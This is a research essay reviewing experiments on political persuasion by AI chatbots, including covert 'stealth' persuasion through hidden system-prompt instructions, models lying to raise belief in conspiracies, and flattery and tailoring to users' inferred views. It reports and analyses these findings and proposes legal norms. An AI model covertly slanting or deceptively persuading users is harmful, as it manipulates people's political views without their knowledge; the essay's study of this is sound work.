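The puzzles had known answers, and participants had no party or cause at stake. The first three experiments used students at one American university, and nobody was paid more for being right. Jones and colleagues say it is unclear whether the results would hold for politics, where people often have strong views tied to their identity. Studies of political persuasion usually find much smaller effects.

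The finding about feedback is still relevant because people rarely get feedback on political advice. A voter who asks a chatbot when the polls close will soon find out if it was wrong. If the clerk's assistant tells her that a higher minimum wage will cost jobs, she may wait years for evidence, and by then employment will also have changed for other reasons. Whether better pay for some workers is worth fewer jobs for others depends on what she values, so no later event can show that advice on that question was mistaken. A voter who follows a recommendation in a judicial race may never hear how the judge performed.

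When evidence does arrive, someone has to report and interpret it. In the experiments, the correction came from the researchers, whose authority participants had little reason to question. A voter may hear that a policy failed from a newspaper she distrusts or a party that opposed it, and she may also ask the same chatbot whether it did.

Without feedback, people tend to judge an adviser by whether it agrees with them. In an experiment by Pescetelli and Yeung, cited by Jones and colleagues, participants learned which advisers were good without ever seeing the right answers. They came to trust advisers who confidently agreed with them, which works as long as the participants are usually right themselves. Jones and colleagues prevented participants from learning this way by choosing questions so that they were wrong half the time and the adviser agreed with them half the time. In politics,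 a voter may have little besides agreement by which to judge an adviser, and agreement is better evidence that the adviser shares her opinions than that it is knowledgeable.

Strong opinions offer some protection. Across the four experiments, people who began with the correct answer were harder to mislead the surer they were. The model's estimated success in misleading them fell from 82% at 50% confidence to 60% at 90% confidence. A committed partisan is therefore unlikely to switch parties on a chatbot's advice. Voters deciding a judicial race or an obscure ballot measure probably resemble the unsure participants in the second experiment more closely.

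That experiment's 89% is still not a forecast of how people would act in such a contest. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how people choose among AI advisers, cites earlier research suggesting that people may be less willing to rely on algorithms for subjective tasks.

### From algebra to immigration

A fourteen-year-old who uses an AI tutor at school can tell whether its algebra is right, because his teacher marks the homework. By the end of term he has good evidence that the tutor knows algebra, and then he asks it whether immigration lowers wages. Whether he defers to its answer depends more on how far he extends his trust beyond algebra than on how well he judged the algebra itself.

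In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people use what appeared to be one AI system for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images. The researchers scripted its answers so that its accuracy differed from task to task. Participants carried some of their belief about its accuracy from one task to the next. If they finished one task believing the system was 10 percentage points more accurate, they began the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher. They revised their estimates only about half as fast as the evidence justified. They also accepted the system's answers more often when they believed it was accurate.

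If the pupil's trust worked the same way, rating a tutor at 95% for algebra instead of 65% would raise his initial rating of it on immigration by about 9 to 12 points. Experience would slowly correct an overly high rating on a new practical task, but it might never correct one on immigration.

Biswas and colleagues treat a complete reset as the rational response to a new task. That seems too strict, since a system that is good at grammar is probably somewhat better than average at planning a trip. But skill at algebra is poor evidence of balance on immigration, because a provider or a school could slant the political answers without changing the algebra. None of the tasks in the experiment was political. *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence*, a study of how people judge experts who use AI, cites a comparison of healthcare, finance and law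 in which trust in AI depended on different qualities in each field.

The best-known experiment to combine political and non-political advice tested the reverse effect, of political agreement on whom people consult about a non-political task. In *Epistemic spillovers*, Marks, Copland and colleagues (2019) asked people to sort coloured shapes into "blaps" and "not blaps" and to say whether they agreed with political statements. After each answer, participants saw how one of four other people had responded. These people were in fact algorithms, programmed to agree with the participant's politics 80% or 20% of the time and to be right about the shapes 80% or 50% of the time. Participants then chose whose answers to see when sorting new shapes, and they expected a bonus for doing well.

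| Source | How often participants chose it | Average rating for skill with shapes (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Shared their politics, 80% right | 33% | 75 |
| Shared their politics, 50% right | 30% | 69 |
| Opposed their politics, 80% right | 24% | 63 |
| Opposed their politics, 50% right | 13% | 56 |

Participants rated a political ally who was only guessing above a skilled opponent, even though they had watched both at work. They were also more likely to change their own answer when an ally disagreed with it than when an opponent did. A second experiment, with 101 people, found the same general pattern. Participants chose the guessing ally more often than the skilled opponent, but this time the difference could have been due to chance.

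The pupil's case raises the opposite question of whether a source's skill gives it political influence. Marks and colleagues tested part of this. They found no overall evidence that being good at the shape task made a source seem more similar to the participant, or that similarity explained why people listened to skilled sources. The experiment did not test whether a skilled source could change anyone's political opinions.

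The experiment suggests how political agreement might build trust in an AI system, if people judge software as they judge other people. ChatGPT has matched its answers to the views it inferred from users' stored remarks, and a user who agrees with its politics may also think it better at unrelated tasks, such as spreadsheets. Anyone who wanted to use that trust to change the user's politics would then have to make the chatbot disagree with the user. That could make it seem biased, and *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) found that a chatbot persuades less when it seems biased.

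### Popular creators who rarely mention politics

The closest test of whether non-political trust carries into politics studied human content creators rather than AI. During the 2024 American election campaign, Chmel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *How social media creators shape mass politics*, recruited 4,716 adults under 46 and encouraged some of them to follow five progressive creators on Instagram, TikTok or YouTube. One group's creators mostly covered politics. Another group's mostly covered other topics, such as food or fashion, but had each made around ten videos about policy. A comparison group followed creators who almost never mentioned politics. The main results come from participants who earned money for correct answers in fortnightly quizzes about the creators' non-political videos.

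By election time, both groups that followed progressive-minded creators held more liberal policy views than the comparison group, by about 0.1 standard deviations, partly because the comparison group had moved to the right. The mostly apolitical creators affected policy views about as much as the political ones despite making far fewer political videos, so each of their political videos probably had more effect. Their followers also rated them as more informative and trustworthy.

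This fits the idea that someone whose audience trusts them for their recipes can use that trust to influence the audience's politics. But the apolitical creators also made non-partisan explanations of subjects such as climate change, while the political ones often took a party's side, and a calm explanation might persuade better even from a stranger. The first few videos people watch on a subject may also change their views more than the next fifty, whoever makes them. Chmel and colleagues found the largest effects among followers who felt most connected to their creators, but this is a correlation, and people may feel closer to a creator because they like what the creator says about politics.

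Evidence about AI is more limited. In the eight-week experiment on hidden persuasion, Velez and colleagues first had participants use the chatbot normally for four weeks, and average trust in it rose from 3.27 to 3.42 out of 5. Everyone went through this period, so the experiment cannot show how new users would have responded to the same arguments. None of these studies ran a direct test, which would give some people weeks of good help with ordinary tasks and others poor help, then offer both groups the same political advice.

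### Warmth and personal knowledge

A companion app has fewer chances than a tutor to show that its answers are correct. A man who talks to one every evening may take its advice on voting because its replies are kind, because it has a lot of information about him, or because it has become important to him. Researchers have begun to test these explanations separately, and they have not found several of the effects they expected.

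In the Google DeepMind study *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk with a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. For one group, the chatbot drew on summaries of earlier conversations. For another, it used a profile based on a long questionnaire about the participant's life and personality. For a third, it was given no information about the participant.

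Personalisation had no detectable effect on how close people felt to the chatbot, or on how much bad advice they accepted in a test at the end, where the AI suggested impossible uses for a household object. On the first day, people with a personalised chatbot were less inclined to follow its advice. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot that seems to know someone too soon may feel intrusive. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the chatbot with a memory had nothing to remember on the first day. The instructions telling it to personalise may have changed its replies in some other way.

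Repeated use mattered more. In all three groups, people felt closer to the chatbot as the days passed, thought it more competent and became more willing to take its advice. The increases were small, and because every participant used a chatbot, the study cannot rule out other causes, such as growing used to the daily questionnaire. By contrast, Jones and colleagues found that reliance hardly grew, but their participants started close to the maximum level of reliance and had an adviser that often contradicted them, whereas nobody corrected the relationship advice.

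After the five days, participants in two of the groups, but not the group whose chatbot used the questionnaire, said they were less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances or experts for advice than before. If this happens outside the study, it could weaken one of the few checks on political advice, because a friend may point out what a chatbot left out.

In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) tested warmth together with personal references on a question like a local ballot measure. They told 407 people in Britain about Harborview, an invented city planning a flood barrier. Experts wanted to set money aside for the project's risks, which would leave less for other public services. Participants decided whether to approve this and then questioned an AI assistant that argued the experts had exaggerated the risks.

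The assistant made the same arguments to every participant. With one group, it added praise, greetings and emojis. With a second, it related its points to each person's job, studies or hobbies. A third group got both, and the rest got a plain, neutral assistant.

Neither warmth nor personal references had a significant effect on trust or on how many people changed their decision. With about 100 people in each group, the experiment could have missed small effects on trust. Each feature alone made the assistant less persuasive, by about 7 points on a 100-point scale of confidence in the experts, but an assistant with both was about as persuasive as the neutral version. People who trusted the assistant's competence more were more likely to side with it, but the researchers measured trust after the decision, so participants may have judged the assistant competent because they had just sided with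 it.

Even the neutral assistant was quite influential. Across the four versions, between 54% and 60% of the people who had first approved the experts' budget rejected it after the conversation, while only 9.5% of those who had first rejected it then approved it. There was no comparison group that reconsidered without talking to the assistant, so it is unclear how many people would have changed their minds anyway, but the imbalance is hard to explain without the assistant. None of the participants had lived in Harborview or had a prior opinion about its flood barrier. Many voters likewise have no prior opinion about measures near the bottom of the ballot.

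In the conversations Jones and colleagues examined, flattery was the only tactic in the model's opening message that predicted whether the model would succeed. But the model chose whom to flatter, and it may have flattered people who already seemed ready to agree. Yazan and colleagues assigned praise at random as part of a warm style, and that style made the assistant less persuasive when used without personal references. Random assignment makes this stronger evidence about cause and effect, though the study covers only stock phrases such as "Great question" and a few emojis.

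### Emotional dependence

Shi and colleagues drew on a month-long trial by OpenAI and MIT, which lasted longer than either of these studies and measured emotional dependence directly. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, assigned each of the 981 participants a type of topic and a way to use the chatbot (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice).

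None of these assignments significantly affected loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use. The greater willingness to confide in an AI that Shi and colleagues reported evidently did not lead to a measurable rise in dependence within four weeks.

Fang and colleagues found that people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse results on all four measures, whichever version they had. People who trusted the chatbot more and found it more appealing as company also tended to be more emotionally dependent on it. Both findings are correlations, so the cause could run in either direction. Heavy use may make people lonelier, or lonely people may use a chatbot more, and people may trust a chatbot because they already depend on it. The trial did not measure political opinions, so it cannot show whether dependent users would take a chatbot's advice on how to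 vote.

An affectionate style can even make people trust a chatbot less. In *COMPANIONSIM* (Anthis, Díaz and Shelby, 2026), more than 4,000 people in four countries rated conversations between chatbots and users, most of them simulated. The raters trusted chatbots less when they behaved like companions, for example by claiming feelings or a bond with the user. Women and older people reacted more strongly. But the raters were reading someone else's conversation. The man with the companion app chose his chatbot and comes back to it every evening, so he may find the same words comforting. The ratings also don't measure how much weight he would give the chatbot's advice.

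## One persuasive conversation compared with weeks of small doses

Most experiments on political persuasion by AI test overt persuasion, in which the AI system openly argues for a position on the topic under discussion. They usually involve a single conversation. The clerk, the pupil and the man with the companion app each talk to the same system for months, and politics comes up only now and then. Anyone who wanted to influence them could use stealth persuasion, slipping undisclosed arguments into conversations about other things. Whether many small doses can add up to a large one depends on how strong each dose is and how long its effect lasts, and single-conversation experiments give some idea of both.

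### What one conversation can do

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments of this kind. In them, 76,977 UK adults talked with one of 19 AI models about one of 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average, and rated their agreement with a political statement before and after.

Talking to a model changed people's opinions more than reading a message it wrote. Relative to a control group, a 200-word message by GPT-4o moved opinions roughly 7 points on a 100-point scale, and a conversation with the same model moved them about 10 points, 41% more than the message. With GPT-4.5, a conversation moved opinions 52% more than a message.

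Emphasizing facts increased persuasion much more than personal tailoring did. Giving a model information about the participant added less than half a point on average, while telling it to focus on facts and evidence raised the effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. But the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

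*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that interactive exchanges on controversial American issues were not clearly more persuasive than a generic message. The study that found an advantage for conversation used different models, instructions and issues, so it is hard to know why the two disagree.

Current models can be more persuasive than skilled people in a single text conversation. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared models with professional canvassers and with elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had been paid to research the issues for about eight hours. The models moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did and 5.9 points further than the canvassers did. When the researchers made the AI write messages of human length at human speed,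 it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and it lost its lead over debaters who had received extra coaching.

The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether participants thought it had lied to them. This suggests that people who depend on an AI system for information would not notice if its political claims became less accurate.

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans talked with an AI model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. Models that were free to lie could substantially raise belief in the theory as well as lower it. Participants whom the model had misled reported more trust in AI than those it had argued out of the theory. Instructing the model to give only accurate information made it far less effective at promoting conspiracies,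 and later corrections could reverse the increase in belief.

### Candidates, petitions and unstated aims

People have firmer opinions about presidential candidates than about most policies, so their views of candidates should be harder to change. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, ran experiments before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. In all three countries, talking with an AI system moved people towards the candidate they liked less, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* reports an American effect of nearly 4 points on a 100-point scale after about six minutes of conversation. That is less than half the effect Hackenburg and colleagues usually found on policy issues, but several times the effect of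 a typical political advertisement. Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia points out, so the result may not apply to an ordinary campaign.

Persuading people to act is also different from changing their survey answers. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, asked 14,779 UK adults to put their names and email addresses on real petitions about subjects such as nuclear disarmament. A conversation with an AI model raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another.

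The methods that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. In the second study, arguing from facts about the issue was among the best of eight strategies for changing opinions and the worst for getting people to sign a petition. The effect on signing was mostly among people who already supported the cause. If voting works the same way, a deployer might influence an election without changing anyone's mind, by urging only the users who already agree with it to vote. But signing a petition takes less effort than voting, and nobody has tested this.

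A model may also persuade people without being told to. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) reports an experiment in which 616 people had spoken conversations with a model. The researchers gave the model a stance but did not tell it to change anyone's mind. Opinions still shifted, by different amounts for different stances. An employer's system prompt could therefore affect what the clerk thinks about the minimum wage by describing the firm's position, even if it never mentions persuasion.

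### When people suspect bias

A chatbot is less persuasive if people think it favours the other side. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, the political scientists Matthew DiGiuseppe and Joshua Robison recruited 2,144 Americans who held an economic view that most academic economists reject, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT tried to talk them out of it in three rounds of conversation.

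Some participants first read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. The strongest version of this warning added a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party. Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken view fell by 1.20 on a scale from 0 to 4. With the strongest warning, it fell by 0.86, or 28% less. The share of people who completely reversed their view was 34% without a warning and 22% with the strongest one.

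The people who saw the strongest warning wrote more and argued back more than the others, and afterwards they were less willing to let an AI challenge their opinions again.

Most of the persuasive effect remained even with this warning. A user also needs a reason to be suspicious, and someone whose assistant has seemed fair for months may not have one. The warning worked about as well on people who trusted AI as on people who did not, which suggests that trust alone would not stop a user from taking such a warning seriously.

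### How quickly the effect fades

Several teams have gone back to participants to see how much of the change was left.

| Study | Time since the conversation | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025, political issues | One month | 36% to 42% |
| Lin and colleagues, American voters | Some weeks | About a third |
| Velez and colleagues, social media pilot | Three weeks | About 58% |
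| Velez and colleagues, social media pilot | Nine weeks | About 16% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026, UK policies | Five to ten months | 14% |

In the pilot, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that secretly argued it was good for mental health. Their opinions moved 0.17 standard deviations more than those of people who had a balanced chatbot. After nine weeks the difference was 0.03, too small to distinguish from zero.

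In the longest follow-up, shown in the last row of the table, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9, while the effect of the human persuaders fell from 7.3 to 0.4 and was no longer detectable. So a single conversation can have a small effect that lasts most of a year. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) also found changes in moral judgments after about two weeks, though with only 47 people.

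If one conversation wears off, a deployer could try another. Suppose each weekly conversation moves someone by *d* points, and a share *r* of the accumulated change survives from one week to the next. Just after the *n*th conversation, the total is:

total change = *d* × (1 − *r*ⁿ) ÷ (1 − *r*)

If 80% of a persuasive effect survives each week, 41% remains after four weeks, which is close to what the 2025 experiments found. At that rate, a weekly nudge that moves people half a point would add up to about 2.1 points after eight weeks, and could never exceed 2.5. A weekly conversation that moves them 10 points would add up to about 42, which is hard to believe. People would reach a limit on how far they could move, hear the same arguments again, or get annoyed. These totals depend heavily on whether the eighth dose works as well as the first.

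### Theories of repetition

Psychological research on repetition has produced mixed findings. People tend to like something more after meeting it repeatedly, which is called the *mere exposure* effect. Robert Zajonc demonstrated it in the 1960s with made-up words and unfamiliar characters, which people rated more favourably the more often they had seen them. A policy that keeps coming up in conversation might start to seem normal in the same way.

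In the *illusory truth* effect, people are more likely to judge a statement true if they have encountered it before, even without new evidence for it. One explanation is that a familiar statement is easier to process, and people mistake that ease for a sign of truth.

*Wear-out* works against both. Velez and colleagues cite a 1979 study by John Cacioppo and Richard Petty, who found that agreement with a message rose when people heard it a few times, then fell as they heard it more. Listeners first appreciated the arguments more, then grew bored and began to think of objections. A chatbot might delay the boredom by rephrasing the argument every time, but a user who hears about the same policy whenever she mentions money may start to wonder why the chatbot keeps raising it.

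The number of repetitions a real user would get depends on how often a chatbot can bring up a political subject without seeming strange. These theories don't predict that number, and the best evidence comes from the field experiment by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla.

### Eight weeks of hidden argument

The researchers recruited registered voters by email in California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants were somewhat more Democratic and more interested in politics than voters in general. They spent about four weeks getting used to an ordinary version of the researchers' chatbot, and were paid to complete weekly tasks with it, such as planning a trip or checking a political claim.

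In August 2026, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of these people into three groups. In the stealth group, 1,422 people got a chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue against their view of universal basic income. Another 1,106 kept the ordinary chatbot. The remaining 632 also kept it, but at the end of the eight weeks they had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view. Everyone received $4 for each week they had at least ten conversations.

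The hidden instruction was mild. When a conversation already touched on subjects such as jobs, taxes or poverty, the chatbot was to add "one or two sentences" for or against basic income. It could do this at most once per conversation and had to drop the subject if it did not fit.

Velez and colleagues chose basic income to give stealth persuasion a good chance of working. Few Americans have fixed opinions about it, politicians in both parties have supported similar ideas, and it is easy to mention when someone is worried about work or money. At the end, 2,566 people answered three questions about it, including whether they supported payments of $1,500 a month.

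| Result | Eight weeks of stealth persuasion | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |
| Change on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Change in support for $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Typical length of the passages naming basic income | 54 words | 212 words |
| Feeling that the chatbot was trying to persuade | 0.13 SD higher | 1.55 SD higher |
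| Feeling that the chatbot was biased | 0.12 SD higher | 1.28 SD higher |

All the changes in attitude are towards the side the chatbot argued for. The stealth effect is barely distinguishable from zero, with a 95% confidence interval from zero to 0.069. The change of one percentage point is less certain, since the data are compatible with a loss of up to 1.6 points or a gain of up to 3.7. The tops of both ranges are far below the effect of the overt conversation.

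The chatbot could persuade people. In a separate test before the experiment, the two models behind it moved opinions on basic income by 0.56 and 0.82 standard deviations when they argued openly. The social media pilot shows that a hidden instruction can work when people are already talking about the subject.

### Why rarity is only part of the explanation

Velez and colleagues had expected nearly everyone in the stealth group to see basic income mentioned at least once, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added the economic news stories and suggested topics described earlier, which raised the share to 60% by the end.

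Those people lower the average effect, because the hidden instruction was unlikely to change the views of anyone whose conversations it never affected. To correct for this, the researchers divided the average effect by the increase in the share of people who had heard the chatbot argue its assigned side. That share was 51 percentage points higher in the stealth group. The increase is below 60% because some mentions of basic income did not argue for the assigned side.

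effect on people reached = 0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.067 SD

The researchers calculated the published figure, 0.068, from unrounded numbers. The calculation assumes that the instruction had no effect on people who never heard the argument.

The overt conversation was about ten times as effective as the stealth treatment. Rarity accounts for a factor of about two, which leaves a factor of about five to explain. The corrected figure is less than a fifth of the roughly 0.36 expected if rarity were the whole explanation.

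The hidden arguments were much shorter, and they came up while the user was thinking about something else. Their effects had also had time to fade. Among people who had a conversation suitable for mentioning basic income within a day of the final survey, the corrected effect was 0.14 standard deviations, or about two-fifths of the overt effect. This comparison is less reliable than the main one because the groups depend on what people chose to talk about, but it fits the evidence that persuasion wears off.

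A company could tell its chatbot to argue harder, but users might like the answers less. The researchers used the overt instruction to generate new replies to 437 opening messages from real conversations. A separate AI model, trained to predict which answers people prefer, favoured the stealth reply over the overt one 67% of the time.

### Whether the doses built up

The effect showed no sign of growing over time. The researchers asked about basic income in seven weekly surveys, and the difference between the stealth group and the others stayed between −0.020 and 0.023 standard deviations. None of the weekly differences was distinguishable from zero.

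People who heard more arguments were not more persuaded either. Velez and colleagues used each person's conversations from the first four weeks to predict how many chances the chatbot would have to raise basic income. The third of users with the most predicted chances later heard the chatbot's arguments in an average of 1.87 conversations, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest. The stealth effect was no larger among users with more predicted chances.

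This is weaker evidence against build-up than it may seem. Each weekly estimate had a margin of error of nearly 0.04, which is larger than the final effect, so the surveys could have missed gradual growth. Most people also didn't encounter the topic until the last few weeks.

The average person in the stealth group had about 1.2 conversations in which the chatbot argued its assigned side. The treatment lasted eight weeks, but most people received one short dose or none. The experiment is strong evidence that ordinary use gives a chatbot few opportunities for stealth persuasion, but it can't show what happens when someone hears a political argument from the same assistant twenty times. Mere exposure, illusory truth and wear-out all depend on repetition, so they had little chance to operate.

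In the social media pilot, the effect shrank after the instruction ended. It might have kept growing if people had gone on persuading themselves.

### What the users noticed

Even this restrained instruction made people in the stealth group slightly more likely to feel that the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them. They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it, by 0.11 standard deviations in each case. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company that tried this could lose customers, and that it may be hard to make stealth persuasion both effective and unnoticed by changing a chatbot's instructions alone.

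During the eight weeks, the stealth group sent about as many messages as the other groups and trusted the chatbot about as much. But all the participants were paid to use it, so this does not prove that paying customers would have stayed.

Dependence weakens this kind of protection. A dissatisfied ChatGPT user can switch to a competitor in a few minutes, but the clerk must use the assistant her firm installed, even if she finds it biased. The pupil cannot choose another tutor for his schoolwork, and the man with the companion app would lose his evening company if he left. People in the experiment became less willing to stay, but a provider or deployer has less reason to worry about that if its users cannot easily leave.

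Suspicion may still protect them by leading them to argue back. DiGiuseppe and Robison found that people do this when they think a chatbot is on the other side, and a clerk can do it even if she has to keep using the assistant. But the stealth group was only slightly suspicious, while people in the bias experiment had read an explicit warning.

### Other studies of repeated contact

The conversations in *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) are the closest thing to a series of open arguments. In the study, 770 Italian adults talked with the same AI model about the same subject (climate change, health misinformation or anxiety about mathematics) once a week for four weeks. After each session, participants rated how convinced they still were of their original arguments and how much the conversation had changed their opinion.

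Carrillo and colleagues published the data for others to use but did not estimate whether opinions moved further each week. Anyone who tries to do so will lack a comparison group that did something else for the four weeks. Of the 2,644 people who registered, only 770 finished all four sessions and passed the quality checks, and those who found the conversations irritating may well have left early. People are also not very good at reporting how much their own opinions have changed.

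The conversations were unusual too, because the website encouraged participants to challenge the model and a hidden instruction told the model never to let them change the subject. Few people would accept that from an assistant they use for work. The models were not told to argue for a particular side, so the data are better suited to studying how people respond to repeated debate than to measuring the effect of a political campaign.

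Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) studied more frequent contact in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. In their trial, 2,028 UK adults talked with a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, either about personal and emotional subjects or about British policy debates. The researchers adjusted the model's internal workings to make some versions act friendly and eager for a relationship, and others cool and formal.

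In the first session, people rated the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the cool ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth the gap was 4 points. Yet people became sadder each week about the conversations ending, and this sadness grew faster with the friendly versions. So a chatbot may become less enjoyable over time without becoming easier to give up.

People who discussed policy relied on the chatbot less than those who discussed personal matters, and the gap widened from about 7 points to 10 over the month. Reliance included acting on the chatbot's advice and wanting to bring problems to it. The results suggest that political talk by itself does not make people attached to the chatbot, but they do not show whether a month of policy debates changed anyone's politics.

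### Persuasion outside experiments

Two weeks after the American midterms, Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for evidence that AI persuasion had affected elections and found none. AI systems may be able to out-argue champion debaters, and every campaign and intelligence agency could use the technology. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, had argued in September that turning persuasive ability into real influence may be harder than the experiments suggest.

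A plausible reason is that people in the other studies were paid to discuss politics, while few people choose to do so with a chatbot for ten minutes. In the field experiment, only about 0.7% of conversations on the researchers' own platform concerned the midterms, even at the height of the campaign.

The absence of evidence is only partly reassuring. Journalists could probably find traces of a campaign that used chatbots to message voters, but they might not find traces of an employer slanting a private assistant, because outsiders rarely have access to the firm's version. A shift of one percentage point, if the estimate is right, could decide a close race but would be almost impossible to detect in the result.

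### How far the results apply to people who depend on AI

The field experiment probably made persuasion look easier than it usually is. Opinions on abortion or immigration are much harder to change than opinions on basic income. Abortion also accounted for only 0.04% of conversations and immigration for 0.3%, compared with 1.8% for economic problems. The researchers also added features to create more openings for persuasion.

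Other features of the study may have made persuasion look harder. The participants had used the chatbot for only four weeks, and they had agreed to take part after being warned that they might see persuasive information. The researchers changed only the models' instructions and did not train them to persuade. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues found that such training could make some models much more persuasive.

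Nobody has measured the effect of a year of daily help from an AI, so it is unclear how much a longer acquaintance would add to its influence. The stealth effect was 0.060 standard deviations among people who already trusted the chatbot and 0.021 among those who did not, but the difference could easily be due to chance. In one comparison by Jones and colleagues, a good record made an AI adviser more persuasive but had no such effect for human advisers. Hackenburg and colleagues note that participants in their 2026 study did not know their human or AI persuaders, and that messages between people who know each other can be unusually effective.

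The biggest difference is that no participant was dealing with an employer, a teacher or a companion. Velez and colleagues say that survey experiments overstate the danger because chatbots "cannot force users into overt persuasion". That is true of a consumer app, whose users choose what to talk about, but an employer can decide what its staff work on. The insurance firm could ask the clerk to spend an afternoon using the assistant to prepare a leaflet on the costs of a higher minimum wage. As part of her job, she would then have a long, detailed conversation about the ballot measure, much like the overt one in the experiment.

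A school has the same power without any political motive. When a teacher sets an essay on immigration, the pupil has to discuss the subject and may spend an hour on it with his tutor. This removes the shortage of openings that frustrated the researchers. If the tutor has a slant, the effect of an overt conversation probably indicates the danger better than the effect of a passing remark, especially for a pupil who has not yet formed an opinion.

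The man with the companion app gives it a chance to influence him when he asks who he should vote for. Such questions are rare in conversations with AI, but that doesn't protect him once he has asked. The American voters in the experiments by Lin and colleagues moved by nearly 4 points, even though they knew the AI would try to persuade them. He would have less reason to be on his guard, because he would be asking for advice from something he regards as a friend.

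## Which of the old rules carry over, and the general norms proposed

The managers of the Almaden mine could tell how a man voted by the colour of his ticket, and could dismiss him from his job at the town's main employer. An insurance firm that installs an AI assistant has part of this power over its clerks. A company that offers a chatbot to the public has very little, although far more people read what the chatbot writes. The old rules therefore suit the insurance firm much better than the chatbot company.

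### Testing the comparison part by part

To control someone's vote, an employer or landlord had to be able to threaten them with a loss and see how they voted, and the voter had to be unable to leave easily. The people who control AI systems meet these conditions to varying degrees.

| Who controls the system | Loss they can impose | What they can see | What it costs the user to leave |
|---|---|---|---|
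| The clerk's employer | Her job | Her conversations, if the firm keeps them | Finding another job |
| The pupil's school | A worse grade | His conversations, in many school products | Changing schools |
| The maker of the companion app | The company he relies on | A long and intimate record | Losing that company |
| The provider of a consumer chatbot | His account | His conversations | A few minutes, if a rival product will do |

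None of them can see how the user votes, which is the biggest difference from Almaden. The employer comes closest to Almaden because it can dismiss the clerk and may be able to read her questions, and she cannot refuse to use the assistant. Any threat would have to be over what she types and says, so the laws against punishing workers for their opinions carry over almost unchanged. A court might still have to decide whether asking an assistant about a ballot measure counts as political activity under a state's law. A conversation that her employer cannot open would be the nearest equivalent of the secret ballot, because it would lower her chance of being found out.

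The pupil is fourteen and too young to vote, so his school can't coerce his vote. It can still give him a reason to write what it wants to read, and it can shape opinions that will later affect how he votes.

The comparison fails for a provider acting alone. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) lets the company warn, limit or cut off people who break its rules, but those rules concern harmful uses, not users' opinions. Suppose a provider did threaten to close accounts over votes. The labourer in the earlier example valued his vote at $10. If replacing his chatbot were $5 worth of trouble, he would ignore the threat even if the provider were certain to find out how he voted. A freelancer who has built a business on one company's model has more to lose, but the provider would have to send its threat to many customers, and any of them could publish it.

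A provider can change what people believe. The secret ballot does not prevent that, and the retaliation laws do not apply because nobody has been punished. The closest old case is the notice at the Sanford Mills, which came from the only party that knew whether it was true.

### Undue influence in contract law

Courts have long dealt with trusted advisers who make no threats, mostly in disputes over gifts and loans. In *Allcard v Skinner*, an 1887 English Court of Appeal case, a woman had joined an Anglican sisterhood and given its superior about £7,000. She had vowed poverty and obedience, and the sisterhood's rules forbade her to seek outside advice without permission. After leaving, she sued for what remained of the money. The judges did not accuse the superior of fraud or greed, but held that the woman could have had the gift undone because she had made it under the superior's influence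 and without independent advice. She lost because a majority ruled that she had waited too long to sue.

*Royal Bank of Scotland v Etridge* gave the doctrine its modern form in 2001. Most of the people appealing were wives who had offered the family home as security for their husbands' business debts. In the leading judgment in the House of Lords, Lord Nicholls said that someone in this position must show that she placed trust and confidence in the other party, and that the transaction "calls for explanation". Giving away a house calls for explanation, unlike giving a Christmas present. If she shows both, the other side has to produce evidence that she decided freely, and will normally lose without it. For some relationships, such as doctor and patient, the law presumes the influence.

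The usual answer to such a claim is that the person had independent advice. That isn't always enough, because a person can understand good advice and still give in to someone she trusts.

A political norm could borrow this reasoning. Suppose a candidate promises to regulate companion apps, and the man with the companion app is advised by it to vote against her. He trusts the app, and the advice serves the company that makes it, so the advice calls for explanation. The company would have to show where the advice came from, for instance by producing the system prompt. This is fairer than asking him to prove that the app is slanted, since he cannot see the prompt and has only his own conversations as evidence.

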